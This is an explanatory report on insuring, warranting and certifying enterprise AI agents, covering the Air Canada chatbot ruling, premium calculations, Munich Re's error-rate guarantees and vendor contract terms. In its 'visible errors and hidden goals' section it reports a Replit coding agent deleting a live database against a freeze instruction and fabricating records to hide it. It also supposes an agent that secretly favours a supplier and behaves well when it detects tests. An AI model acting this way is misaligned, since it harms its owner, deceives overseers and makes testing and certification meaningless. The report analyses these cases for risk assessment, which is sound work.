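# Insurance, warranties and certification for enterprise AI agents

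## How a company can shift the risk of an AI agent that fails

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans, and acts through software tools with little or no human approval. Companies use agents to deal with customers, write software and buy supplies. When an agent fails, the company that deployed it usually bears the loss. The company can pass on part of that loss through an insurance policy, a performance guarantee or a supplier's indemnity. It can also ask for a certificate, which doesn't cover losses but offers outside evidence that the agent works. Each of these depends on an estimate of how the agent will fail.

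### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known loss in this field was small and came from a chatbot that could only answer questions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, set out the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not give a refund.

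Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. This required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also cited the terms of its tariff but did not give the tribunal the text. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

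Rivers awarded damages, although retellings usually say that the airline honoured a refund rule its AI invented. "Invented" is probably too strong. An airline spokesperson said that the chatbot dated from before generative AI was available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a note from the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that the reply was pre-scripted and was wrong or out of date. Anyone pricing the risk would want to know whether the reply was scripted or generated, because a faulty script gives the same wrong answer to every customer who asks, so one fault leads to a series of identical claims. A language model that makes things up misleads only some customers, at a rate that a tester can estimate.

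Air Canada paid the C$812 itself. CTV News reported in *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* that the airline said it would comply with the ruling, and neither an insurer nor a software supplier was a party to the case. The loss would have fallen below the deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) of almost any commercial policy, and the tribunal's decisions set no precedent. The case is still useful because it is simple enough that one can consider who else might have paid under each instrument.

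### Four instruments

| Instrument | Who promises what to whom | What the promiser must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | An insurer promises a company, in return for a premium, to pay for losses of a named kind | How often such losses will occur and how much each will cost |
| Performance guarantee or warranty | A vendor promises its customer to pay if a system misses an agreed measure, whether or not anyone was negligent | How the system normally scores on that measure, and how likely it is to slip |
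| Indemnity | A vendor promises its customer to bear certain losses or legal claims | Which claims the product could provoke, and how customers will use it |
| Certificate | A certifier states, to anyone who relies on it, that a system or organisation met a published standard | The results of an audit or of tests against that standard |

Ordinary liability insurance fits Moffatt's claim most directly. The airline would have reported the claim, and the insurer would have paid the award and the legal costs above the deductible, because the tribunal found the airline at fault. Such a policy applies only when the policyholder is at fault or is accused of being at fault.

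A performance guarantee, or warranty, pays the customer without a lawsuit. Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners, quoted by the risk managers' association GARP, says that under errors-and-omissions cover, the usual insurance against mistakes in professional or technology services, the customer would have to sue the technology provider to get the money. Under a warranty, he says, the customer is paid when a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters" and causes a loss, so someone must define those parameters beforehand. The German reinsurer Munich Re, which has insured AI models since 2018, uses a model's past results to estimate the chance that it will underperform, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

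The start-up Armilla sells a cross between insurance and a performance warranty. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reposted Financial Times article, describes a policy that covers damages and legal fees when a third party sues, but only if the insurer judges that the AI has performed below initial expectations. Armilla gives the example of a chatbot whose answers were once correct 95 per cent of the time and are now correct 85 per cent of the time. If accuracy had stayed at 95 per cent, the buyer would have borne the cost of the remaining errors. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had done worse than expected. If that chatbot had given the same outdated answer since it was installed, its performance would not have declined, and the claim might well have failed.

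If an outside firm had built the chatbot, Air Canada could have tried to recover the money from that firm. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine expect that such a developer would reply that the airline had trained the system badly. Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons compares this to an employer suing a staffing agency over a troublesome temp, where each side blames the other. An indemnity settles that dispute in advance, at least for the claims it lists. The vendor has good reason to keep the list narrow, because the customer supplies the instructions and much of the data, which leaves the vendor only partly in control of the risk it takes on.

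A certificate would not have paid Air Canada anything. Its value depends on what the certifier checked, and a certifier who reviewed the airline's procedures might never have asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that firms that audit AI lose little money when they are wrong, whereas an insurer has to pay for its own misjudgements. They conclude that insurers should use certificates and discipline the firms that issue them. The lead author has an interest in that conclusion because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, and also arranges insurance. Even so, they do not treat a certificate as a substitute for underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. Two certified agents may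 share a model and safeguards but carry very different risks if one executes trades for a brokerage and the other summarises documents inside a law firm.

### What goes into a premium

A maker of soup or shoes knows what the product cost before selling it. An insurer does not, as Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, explain. The insurer has to set the price so that it will cover costs that lie in the future:

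Premium = losses + claim-handling costs + other expenses + profit

The expected loss is the number of claims (frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (severity). Some expenses, such as a broker's commission, grow with the premium itself, so the version in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* puts them in the denominator:

Premium = (expected claims cost + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

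Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, one in 10,000 leads to a paid claim, and the average claim costs C$1,000, including handling. The insurer then expects 20 claims a year, costing C$20,000 in total. If fixed expenses are C$4,000, and variable expenses and profit are 15 per cent and 5 per cent of the premium, the premium is C$24,000 ÷ 0.80, or C$30,000.

The calculation is easy, but the error rate of "one in 10,000" is hard to estimate. Werner and Modlin stress that past claims matter only so far as they help to estimate future ones. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, past claims become a less reliable guide. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' research body, expects this kind of uncertainty to bring extra charges and low limits. If the underwriter in the example adds half the expected loss as a margin for uncertainty about the error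 rate, the premium rises by C$12,500 to C$42,500 (34,000 ÷ 0.80).

A policy's wording matters as much as its price. The trigger is the event that must happen before the insurer pays. In an ordinary liability policy, the trigger is a legal claim; Armilla's policy also requires a fall in performance. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, gave the example of a general technology policy that covers up to $5 million but caps AI-related liabilities at $25,000. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover. The Geneva Association, for instance, expects insurers to exclude deliberate defamation using AI but still cover accidents.

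Insurance also changes how buyers behave. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, an insured airline might stop checking its chatbot's answers against its own web pages. The usual remedy is a deductible, which gives policyholders a reason to stay careful because they pay the first part of each loss.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart. If ten careful firms each have an expected loss of C$10,000 and ten careless ones C$50,000, an insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge each C$30,000 just to cover claims. The careful firms find that too expensive and leave, so the price for the rest must rise to C$50,000. There are signs that this could happen in AI insurance. In a survey of businesses in six countries, the Geneva Association found stronger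 demand among firms that had already suffered severe failures of generative AI, while frequent small failures did not necessarily raise demand. A firm may have become more careful since a bad loss, but an insurer would struggle to know. According to The Actuary's *Insights*, insurers have difficulty verifying a business's controls because they cannot fully see how it builds and governs its AI tools.

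Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. An insurer can normally expect only a few of its customers to have large losses in any year. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80 per cent of the market for the models that enterprises build on, according to figures in Trout and colleagues. A defect in one of those models could bring claims from an airline, a bank and a hospital in the same week, and selling more policies would add to the insurer's exposure instead of spreading the risk.

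### Visible errors and hidden goals

A chatbot that only answers questions causes harm when someone relies on its answer. Moffatt had to see the reply, believe it and buy the tickets, and the tribunal had to find that this reliance was reasonable. An agent can cause harm without anyone relying on what it says, because it can place the order, move the money or change the software itself, and its owner may learn of a mistake only afterwards. The loss can also fall on the owner rather than a customer. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. When an agent damages its owner's data, there may be nobody to sue the owner, and liability insurance then doesn't help. The owner needs first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses.

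Trout and colleagues class the Air Canada case as a reliability failure and the Replit case as an alignment failure, which they define as the pursuit of objectives that diverge from what the developer or customer intended. This definition covers honest misunderstanding as well as scheming. To price or certify an agent, it helps to ask more narrowly whether the failure shows up when somebody looks for it. An observable error rate is the share of tasks, in tests or in use, on which an agent visibly fails a stated criterion. A hidden goal is an aim a model pursues that neither its developer nor its user intended and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

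Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent buy its parts, and the agent sometimes misreads prices. A tester gives it 500 trial orders and finds ten mistakes, an error rate of 2 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. The agent misreads prices just as often when nobody is testing it, so the estimate applies to real orders if the trial orders resemble them. The underwriter can then calculate the expected loss by multiplying the rate by the number of orders and the average cost of a misread price.

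Now suppose that the agent reads every price correctly but favours one supplier whenever it judges that nobody is checking. If it recognises the 500 trial orders as a test, it makes no mistakes on them. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is 0.6 per cent for 500 clean trials and 0.06 per cent for 5,000. But the rule assumes that the agent treats trial and real orders alike, and this agent does not. With more tests of the same kind, the underwriter can become more confident only about how the agent behaves when it believes it is being checked. The manufacturer could therefore obtain a clean certificate and a low premium while still regularly overpaying one supplier.

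A hidden goal could still be detected in principle. An auditor might find the pattern by comparing the favoured supplier's invoices with market prices, and a test that the agent mistook for real work might also expose it. Insurers have long covered theft by employees, even though a thief behaves well under supervision. That precedent is of limited help because employees differ from one another and insurers have long experience of how often they steal, whereas every copy of a model could share the same hidden goal. Trout and colleagues similarly observe that phishing can fool employees, but that nobody updates all their psychologies and deploys them simultaneously.

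Trout and colleagues find that traditional policies do not adequately address whether exclusions apply when an agent deceives people or does harm against its developer's wishes. Better drafting could settle who pays in such a case, but insurers would still not know how likely it is, and buyers would still not know whether the agent on offer would behave this way. Actuaries already have methods for assessing the agent that misreads prices. For the agent that favours a supplier, it is unclear whether an underwriter or certifier can measure the hidden goal at all, or only the agent's visible errors.

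## 2018 to 2026: insuring a model's measured error rate

Insurers learned to price visible AI errors on systems much simpler than agents. According to Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, the company wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud, and its first for a large language model in 2019. Munich Re now sells this cover as aiSure. The models it covers typically answer one kind of question repeatedly, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, and somebody later finds out whether each answer was right. An insurer can therefore estimate a model's error rate without waiting for claims.

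aiSure found few buyers at first, and Munich Re set up a dedicated team only in 2021, according to Banham's *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, a trade-magazine article from November 2022. Martin Eling, a professor of insurance management at the University of St. Gallen, told Banham that aiSure was "just play money" for a company of Munich Re's size. Eling thought the company was entering the market early to gather data on how often AI fails and how much the failures cost.

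### Backing a vendor's promise

In the version for vendors, the vendor gives its customer a performance guarantee with a threshold for the model's error rate, and Munich Re agrees in a separate policy to reimburse the vendor for what it pays out. Peter Bärnreuther, a Munich Re underwriter, explained the claims process in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, an episode of Deighan and Diesinger's podcast (2025). The customer reports the error with some proof, and the vendor pays the customer and then claims the money from Munich Re.

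Most of these vendors are start-ups, and Bärnreuther says they more often lack a reputation than a good product. He compares Munich Re's review to the stamp of approval from the German testing body TÜV SÜD, except that Munich Re also pays if the model fails. His point is fair, although he is describing his own company's product.

A company can also insure models it uses itself. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes an unnamed regional bank that wants to value properties with its own models before it grants mortgages. The bank's professional indemnity insurance covered it when human valuers set a price too high, but the bank worries that a model could make the same mistake. Munich Re reviews the model and covers the loss if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This trigger is harder to apply than an error rate,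 because somebody has to judge how a human would have valued the same house.

### From a test to a payout

Michael Berger, then head of Munich Re's AI insurance team, described the process in an interview with the research firm Emerj. The insurer and the vendor first agree on what the model is for, and the guarantee covers only that use. They then choose a measure, such as the share of faulty parts that a quality-control system catches. To calculate it, they need a "ground truth", a record of the right answers to check the model against.

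The vendor then tests the model on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. Munich Re looks at more than the average score. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for actuaries by Prosiegel, lists stress tests and the variation in performance over time and between subsets of the data. A model that errs on 4 per cent of cases every month is a better risk than one whose error rate varies between 1 and 7 per cent, even if the averages match. Munich Re also reviews how the vendor trains, monitors and updates the model.

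Munich Re uses the test and the review to estimate how likely the model is to do better or worse on the measure than it did in the test, and by how much. The threshold depends on this probability distribution. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation", so the vendor or its customer still bears the cost of the expected errors. He compares this to reinsurance, where the reinsurer takes on the risk that another insurer's claims turn out higher than expected.

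The last step is to set the payout. Berger ties it to the size of the shortfall, partly to discourage anyone from exaggerating a failure. One client's models flagged social media posts about drug and weapon sales. If the models missed the agreed standard, the guarantee would compensate for the cost of extra human moderators.

### A worked example

Suppose a vendor sells a model that assigns a company's invoices to tax categories. In a test, it gets 80 of 2,000 invoices wrong, an error rate of 4 per cent. The vendor guarantees that the rate will not exceed 5 per cent over the next 10,000 invoices, about a year's work. The policy pays 1,000 euros for each error beyond the 500 that the guarantee allows.

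The model's error rate in a given year may differ from 4 per cent for two reasons. First, the vendor tested only 2,000 invoices, so the true rate may not be 4 per cent. The standard deviation, a measure of how far such an estimate typically strays, is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000), or 0.44 percentage points. Second, even if the true rate is exactly 4 per cent, the observed rate will vary by chance from year to year. With 10,000 invoices a year, the standard deviation of that variation is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000), or 0.20 points. The combined standard deviation is √(0.44² + 0.20²), or about 0.48 points.

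The threshold is one point above the expected rate, which is 2.08 standard deviations. If the yearly rate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), it will exceed the threshold with a probability of about 1.9 per cent, and the average payout in those bad years will be about 17,500 euros. The expected payout is therefore about 325 euros a year. The general formula is:

Expected payout = cases × payment per error × s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

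Here *s* is the standard deviation (0.0048) and *z* is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations (2.08). φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. Emerj's *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024* lists tolerance, stability and severity as the influences on a premium. In this example, they correspond roughly to the one-point gap below the threshold, the 0.48-point standard deviation and the 1,000 euros per error.

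The figure of 325 euros depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Expected payout |
|---|---|
| None | About €325 |
| The vendor tests 20,000 invoices and again finds 4 per cent wrong | Less than €1 |
| Errors come in batches of three | About €4,600 |
| The true rate drifts to 5 per cent, with the same spread | About €19,150 |
| The true rate drifts to 6 per cent, with the same spread | About €100,300 |

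More testing nearly eliminates the cost of sampling error but reduces the cost of drift much less. If the vendor had tested 20,000 invoices and the true rate then rose to 5 per cent, the expected payout would still be about 9,600 euros. An underwriter who sees a one-in-ten chance of a drift to 5 per cent should expect to pay about 2,200 euros instead of 325. The test does not measure the risk of drift, which is the costliest part of the total risk, so its results give no reason to choose one in ten over one in five or one in fifty.

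The batches matter because errors by the same software often share a cause. According to Munich Re's *aiSure*, an AI system will keep making its mistakes until somebody identifies and corrects them. Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* reports Berger's stronger claim that the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem, which justify the bell curve, do not hold for AI output errors. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation for unrelated mistakes on invoices, but if each flaw produces three wrong answers, the standard deviation rises to 0.83 points. A tester can look for such batches in the results, but not for drift, which happens after the test.

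### Estimating the chance of a miss

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Singh, 2023), a set of slides from a joint project with Munich Re, breaks claim frequency down into the number of uses and the probability that the model underperforms on each use. The invoice example estimated that probability by simply counting errors. Munich Re's researchers have worked on estimators that need fewer labelled cases and are less likely to understate the risk.

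In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) consider models that predict a number, such as a price. They start from conformal prediction, which takes a confidence level, say 95 per cent, and returns a range around the model's prediction that should contain the true value at least that often. In an insurance contract, the range is already fixed, for example at 10 per cent either side of the predicted price, so the insurer instead wants to know how often the true price will fall outside it.

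Singh and colleagues therefore run the technique in reverse. For each new input, they find the widest conformal range that still fits inside the contract's range and note its failure probability. They then average these probabilities over many inputs. The true value falls outside the narrower range at least as often as it falls outside the contract's range, so on average the estimate does not understate the risk. When the tolerance is fixed and future cases resemble the held-out ones, the method comes down to something very close to counting:

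Estimated failure probability = held-out cases that miss by at least the tolerance ÷ (held-out cases + 1)

The method still needs labelled cases to measure the model's errors, but the new inputs need no labels, so an insurer could use a customer's recent inputs without waiting to learn the right answers. However, the proof holds only on average over many possible samples, and an underwriter has only one. In simulations with 100 random splits of the data, the average estimate erred on the safe side for all four types of model, but individual estimates varied, especially with small data sets.

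A model that chooses between categories usually reports a probability that its answer is right, and an insurer could base its price on that probability. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, warn that these probabilities are often too high, which would lead the insurer to charge too little. They compare ways of correcting the probabilities and adapt the reversed conformal method to categories, but they cannot yet prove that this version errs toward overestimating the risk.

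Munich Re refers readers to both papers when it explains its pricing. Michael von Gablenz, who now heads the AI insurance team, says in Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that the company uses its research findings in pricing and underwriting.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

Prosiegel distinguishes two ways a model can get worse after a good test. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, written as a change in P(X). Suppose the invoice model errs on 2 per cent of small invoices and 10 per cent of large ones, and a quarter of the test invoices were large, which gives the overall rate of 4 per cent. If the customer wins bigger contracts and the share of large invoices rises to three-eighths, the rate reaches 5 per cent, although the model handles each kind of invoice as well as before.

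An insurer can see this change in the invoices and correct for it by giving large invoices in the test more weight. Singh and colleagues tried such weights on simulated data. Under a strong shift, the unweighted methods understated the risk, while the weighted ones on average did not. But the weighted estimates varied widely, and the researchers assumed they knew the exact shift, which an insurer would have to estimate.

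Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the right answer for a given input changes. If the government moves software subscriptions to another tax category, the model will keep using the old one. The invoices look the same, and reweighting the old test cases doesn't help because their labels are now wrong. Singh and colleagues leave abrupt changes in markets and customer behaviour to future work.

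Munich Re has lost money because of drift. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about an insured fraud model that had learned to treat short-notice hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many honest customers began to book at short notice. The model flagged more honest bookings and missed more fraud, its developers could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re had "several small losses". Both kinds of drift probably occurred, since short-notice bookings became more common and also stopped being a good sign of fraud.

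Munich Re limits its exposure by writing policies for one year at a time. It also assesses how quickly a vendor's team could retrain and update the model if something like the pandemic happened again. A new method of attack could defeat many fraud models at once, so Munich Re also caps the total cover it sells for them.

An update to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, could have a similar effect. Bärnreuther gives the example of an update that improves a model overall but makes it more likely to infringe copyright, which would raise the risk on every copyright policy that depends on it. Munich Re tries to spread those policies across different foundation models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues, however, that a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss from a shared model's failure would be more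 than customers would plausibly pay. Caps limit what the insurer pays but leave customers with part of the loss.

### Fraud, solar panels and property prices

According to Bärnreuther, IT security has brought Munich Re the most AI business, followed by renewable energy. Fraud detection suits the method because card companies see thousands of attempted frauds a day, which gives the insurer plenty of test cases. Munich Re's clients include FUGU, which screens online purchases for fraud, and Barker, which values luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral. Barker pays the difference if its valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that warranty. Munich Re's cover for the lending model of another client, MKIII, expressly includes losses from data drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour.

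In solar power, the Austrian software company raicoon (2023) announced a guarantee of "100% fault detection" with no false alarms. It promised to compensate customers for the whole loss from any missed fault or false alarm, and a Munich Re company reimburses raicoon. The software may still err, but the guarantee sets the threshold at zero, so every error leads to a payment and the premium has to cover them all. The same promise on the invoice model would cost an expected 400,000 euros a year. Bärnreuther says that raicoon had enough data to make Munich Re very confident, and that the price depends on whether the guarantee is set at 100 or 99 per cent.

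The payout need not match the customer's loss. TWAICE, a German company that estimates the health of electric-car batteries, compensates customers if an estimate is off by more than 2 per cent. Banham gives the compensation as eight times the price of the battery. Bärnreuther gives it as eight times the fee the customer paid TWAICE for that battery, which would be much less and is more plausible. Either way, a customer who scraps a good battery could receive more or less than the mistake cost.

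In February 2026, the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic began selling its own version. Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* that the policy covers AI developers and vendors for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite the policies, and Munich Re supplies expertise and reinsurance. According to Souter (2026), in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, the policy can pay without anyone alleging negligence. Armilla's cover for falling accuracy, by contrast, applies when a third party sues.

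Mosaic calls the structure "parametric-like". Parametric insurance, such as some earthquake policies, pays when a measurement crosses an agreed level, which makes claims quicker to settle. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gives three possible thresholds: a property valuation within 10 per cent of the final sale price, 95 per cent of defects detected, or 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions caught. Underwriters need a model's past predictions and the actual outcomes to judge whether such a threshold is realistic, and a vendor with a new model has little of this data.

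The policy also covers hallucinations, the false statements that generative models make up, according to Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under cyber and errors-and-omissions policies. Bertram says his underwriters focus on the model and how customers use its outputs, rather than the vendor's industry.

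### Where an open-ended agent breaks the method

When an audience member at a Canadian insurance conference asked Berger about agents, he replied that AI with a real-world impact brings real-world risk. He said insurers don't have to wait for claims before they can price that risk. If developers test a model "in a statistically robust way", he said, an insurer can infer its error distribution from the results. That seems right for an agent that only matches invoices to orders, because its task is fixed, an employee can check each match, and next month's invoices will probably resemble last month's.

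An agent that buys parts for a manufacturer is much harder to test in this way, because the manufacturer may ask it to reorder bolts one day and replace a bankrupt supplier the next. Munich Re's guarantees cover only uses agreed beforehand, so an underwriter would have to exclude replacing the supplier or insure work that nobody has tested. Trout and colleagues would price such systems partly from stress tests, but someone still has to choose which tasks the tests include.

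The right answers are also harder to obtain. A disputed card payment eventually turns out to be fraudulent or genuine, but if the agent accepts a supplier's first offer, the manufacturer may never learn what another supplier would have charged. A tester could still count orders with the wrong part number or price, but the error rate would not include poor bargains.

The agent's decisions also affect the cases it faces later. If it orders too many bolts on Monday, it will face different stock levels on Tuesday, and one mistake can lead to several more. Suppliers may learn which offers it tends to accept and adjust their prices. The held-out cases then no longer represent the future ones.

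Agents' errors can also vary widely in cost, which makes them harder to insure. Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent errors that each cost little, and the invoice policy can pay 1,000 euros per error because one mistake costs much the same as another. A purchasing agent might misread a thousand prices by a cent and then spend half the year's budget on the wrong machine. To estimate the expected loss from a 1 per cent error rate, the underwriter also needs to know how much the agent can spend on one order.

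Singh's framework assumes that users act directly on a model's output, with no human judgement in between. This assumption fits agents better than older models. It is doubtful for a valuation that a loan officer reviews, but it holds for an agent that places its own orders.

The conformal methods also require that the test cases and the future cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about how the model will perform. An agent that recognises tests can violate this requirement even if the market, the suppliers and the tasks stay the same. Berger argued in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that Munich Re's approach "works for any black box model", so the insurer need not understand how a model reaches its answers. This is an advantage for a fraud detector, because the true outcomes eventually reveal its mistakes, whatever their cause,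 but no such record would reveal that a purchasing agent secretly favours one supplier.

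## 2023 to 2026: what AI vendors promise their customers

Most companies that buy an AI agent get no insured guarantee and rely on the vendor's contract. Since 2023, the largest vendors have agreed to defend business customers against copyright claims. They promise much less about wrong answers, and their standard terms leave the customer responsible for most of what an agent does.

### The copyright indemnities

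In September 2023, Microsoft announced a Copilot Copyright Commitment that would start on 1 October (Microsoft, 2023). *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* (Smith and Nowbar, 2023) promised that if a third party sued a business customer for copyright infringement over its use of Microsoft's Copilot assistants or their output, Microsoft would defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement. The customer must leave the content filters and other safety systems on, must not try to generate infringing material, and must have the rights to whatever it feeds into the system. In November, Microsoft extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, which companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

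Google followed in October with two indemnities, which Suggs and Venables (2023) described in *Shared fate*. One covers claims that Google infringed somebody's rights by training its models on their work. The other covers claims about what the models produce, but only for listed products, such as the Duet AI assistant in Gmail and Google Docs. A customer that sets out to infringe loses the second indemnity.

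In its *Business terms*, dated 14 November 2023, OpenAI promised to cover claims that its services or training data infringed intellectual property, except claims arising from the customer's own input, fine-tuning or application. On 19 December, Anthropic announced a similar indemnity for business customers of its Claude models, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

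Critics questioned how far customers could rely on these promises, given the conditions attached. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) thought the rule about input rights might be a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft, since people often don't understand what rights they lack. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) asked whether Google's protection would be meaningful in practice and answered "sort of".

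OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output from the indemnity if the customer modified it or used it in combination with products that OpenAI did not provide. Agents work by passing a model's output to other software, so a strict reading of this exclusion could remove much of the protection for customers who use them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a narrower exclusion, which applies to a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

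### Standard terms in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that other companies use to build agents. OpenAI's terms also cover its own agents, which it calls "dots". Salesforce sells Agentforce, a set of agents for sales and customer service that may run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The terms for Agentforce are in Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) and *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026). The table takes OpenAI's warranties and cap from the May 2025 version of the company's services agreement.

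All three companies exclude consequential loss. Broadly, this is loss that results from the customer's particular circumstances, such as a missed sale, rather than directly from the vendor's breach.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Covers claims about the service and its output, with six exclusions for output | Covers claims about paid use, training data and output, with exclusions | Covers claims that a purchased service infringes; does not mention output |
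| Wrong output | Customer must evaluate accuracy | Provided "as is"; customer must decide where human review is needed | Customer assumes all responsibility |
| Unauthorised agent actions | Customer is responsible for actions that agents take on its behalf | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer assumes responsibility for unpredictable or harmful output |
| Consequential loss | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence | Excluded, including lost profits and data | Excluded, including lost revenue and business interruption |
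| Cap on liability | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' payments for the service concerned, with no stated exception for the indemnity |

OpenAI's terms are the most explicit about agents. ConductAtlas, which logs changes to companies' terms, dates the new clause on customers' responsibilities to 30 September 2026. Under that clause, customers decide what access and authority to give an agent, and must set limits, review the agent's actions and monitor their own accounts. The clause does not specify who bears the loss if the agent ignores those limits. If a company tells an agent to refund no more than $200 and it refunds $2,000, the company could argue that the agent was no longer acting on its behalf. OpenAI could reply that the company gave the agent access to the money and failed to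 supervise it.

Other companies are making similar changes. The web-hosting company Vercel announced in *Updates to legal terms* that it had clarified "shared responsibility" for actions that AI may take on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's or a third party's.

Salesforce warrants that its services will perform materially as its documentation describes. If they don't, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and recover the prepaid fees for the unused period. Its Agentforce documentation warns that the output may be inaccurate or harmful, so a wrong answer might not breach the warranty. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement likewise promises that its services will conform to their documentation, but not that their output will be accurate. Anthropic's terms make no promise about performance.

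The customer also makes promises to the vendor. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a company that builds an application on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to that application. If Air Canada had built its chatbot on OpenAI's models under those terms, and Moffatt had sued OpenAI too, the airline would probably have had to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

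Another clause in Salesforce's agreement could hinder underwriters and certifiers. It prohibits anyone from accessing the services to monitor their performance or for other "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Read literally, the clause would require a customer to get Salesforce's permission before letting an outsider measure an agent's error rate, though it seems aimed at competitors.

Customers get even less protection for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* offer no indemnity for them and limit liability to $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services.

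### How common these terms are

TermScout, a contract analysis company, has counted the terms that AI vendors offer. State of AI, a collection of research notes, reports that 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33 per cent indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, and attributes these figures to TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025. According to Standing Counsel, 17 per cent of AI contracts include a warranty that the product will match its documentation, compared with 42 per cent of ordinary software contracts. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

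Other software contracts also cap liability. Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, found that 99 per cent of agreements for online software set the cap as a multiple of fees, and 96 per cent set it equal to the fees. AI vendors seem to have kept the usual cap while offering fewer warranties. The cap suits agents less well than other software, because an agent with access to a bank account can lose many times its annual fee in an afternoon.

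Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) used TermScout data to compare 880 vendors' forms, 117 customers' forms and 289 negotiated agreements. It treated the forms as each side's opening position and the negotiated agreements as the best evidence of what the market accepts. The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce may likewise be opening positions.

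### Why copyright came first

Copyright was probably the easiest risk for vendors to accept. Microsoft had defended customers against patent claims for roughly two decades, according to Smith and Nowbar, so it had experience with similar promises. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that lawsuits over generative AI had generally targeted the systems' owners, not their users. The owners already faced the main cost of litigation, so indemnifying their customers may have added little to it.

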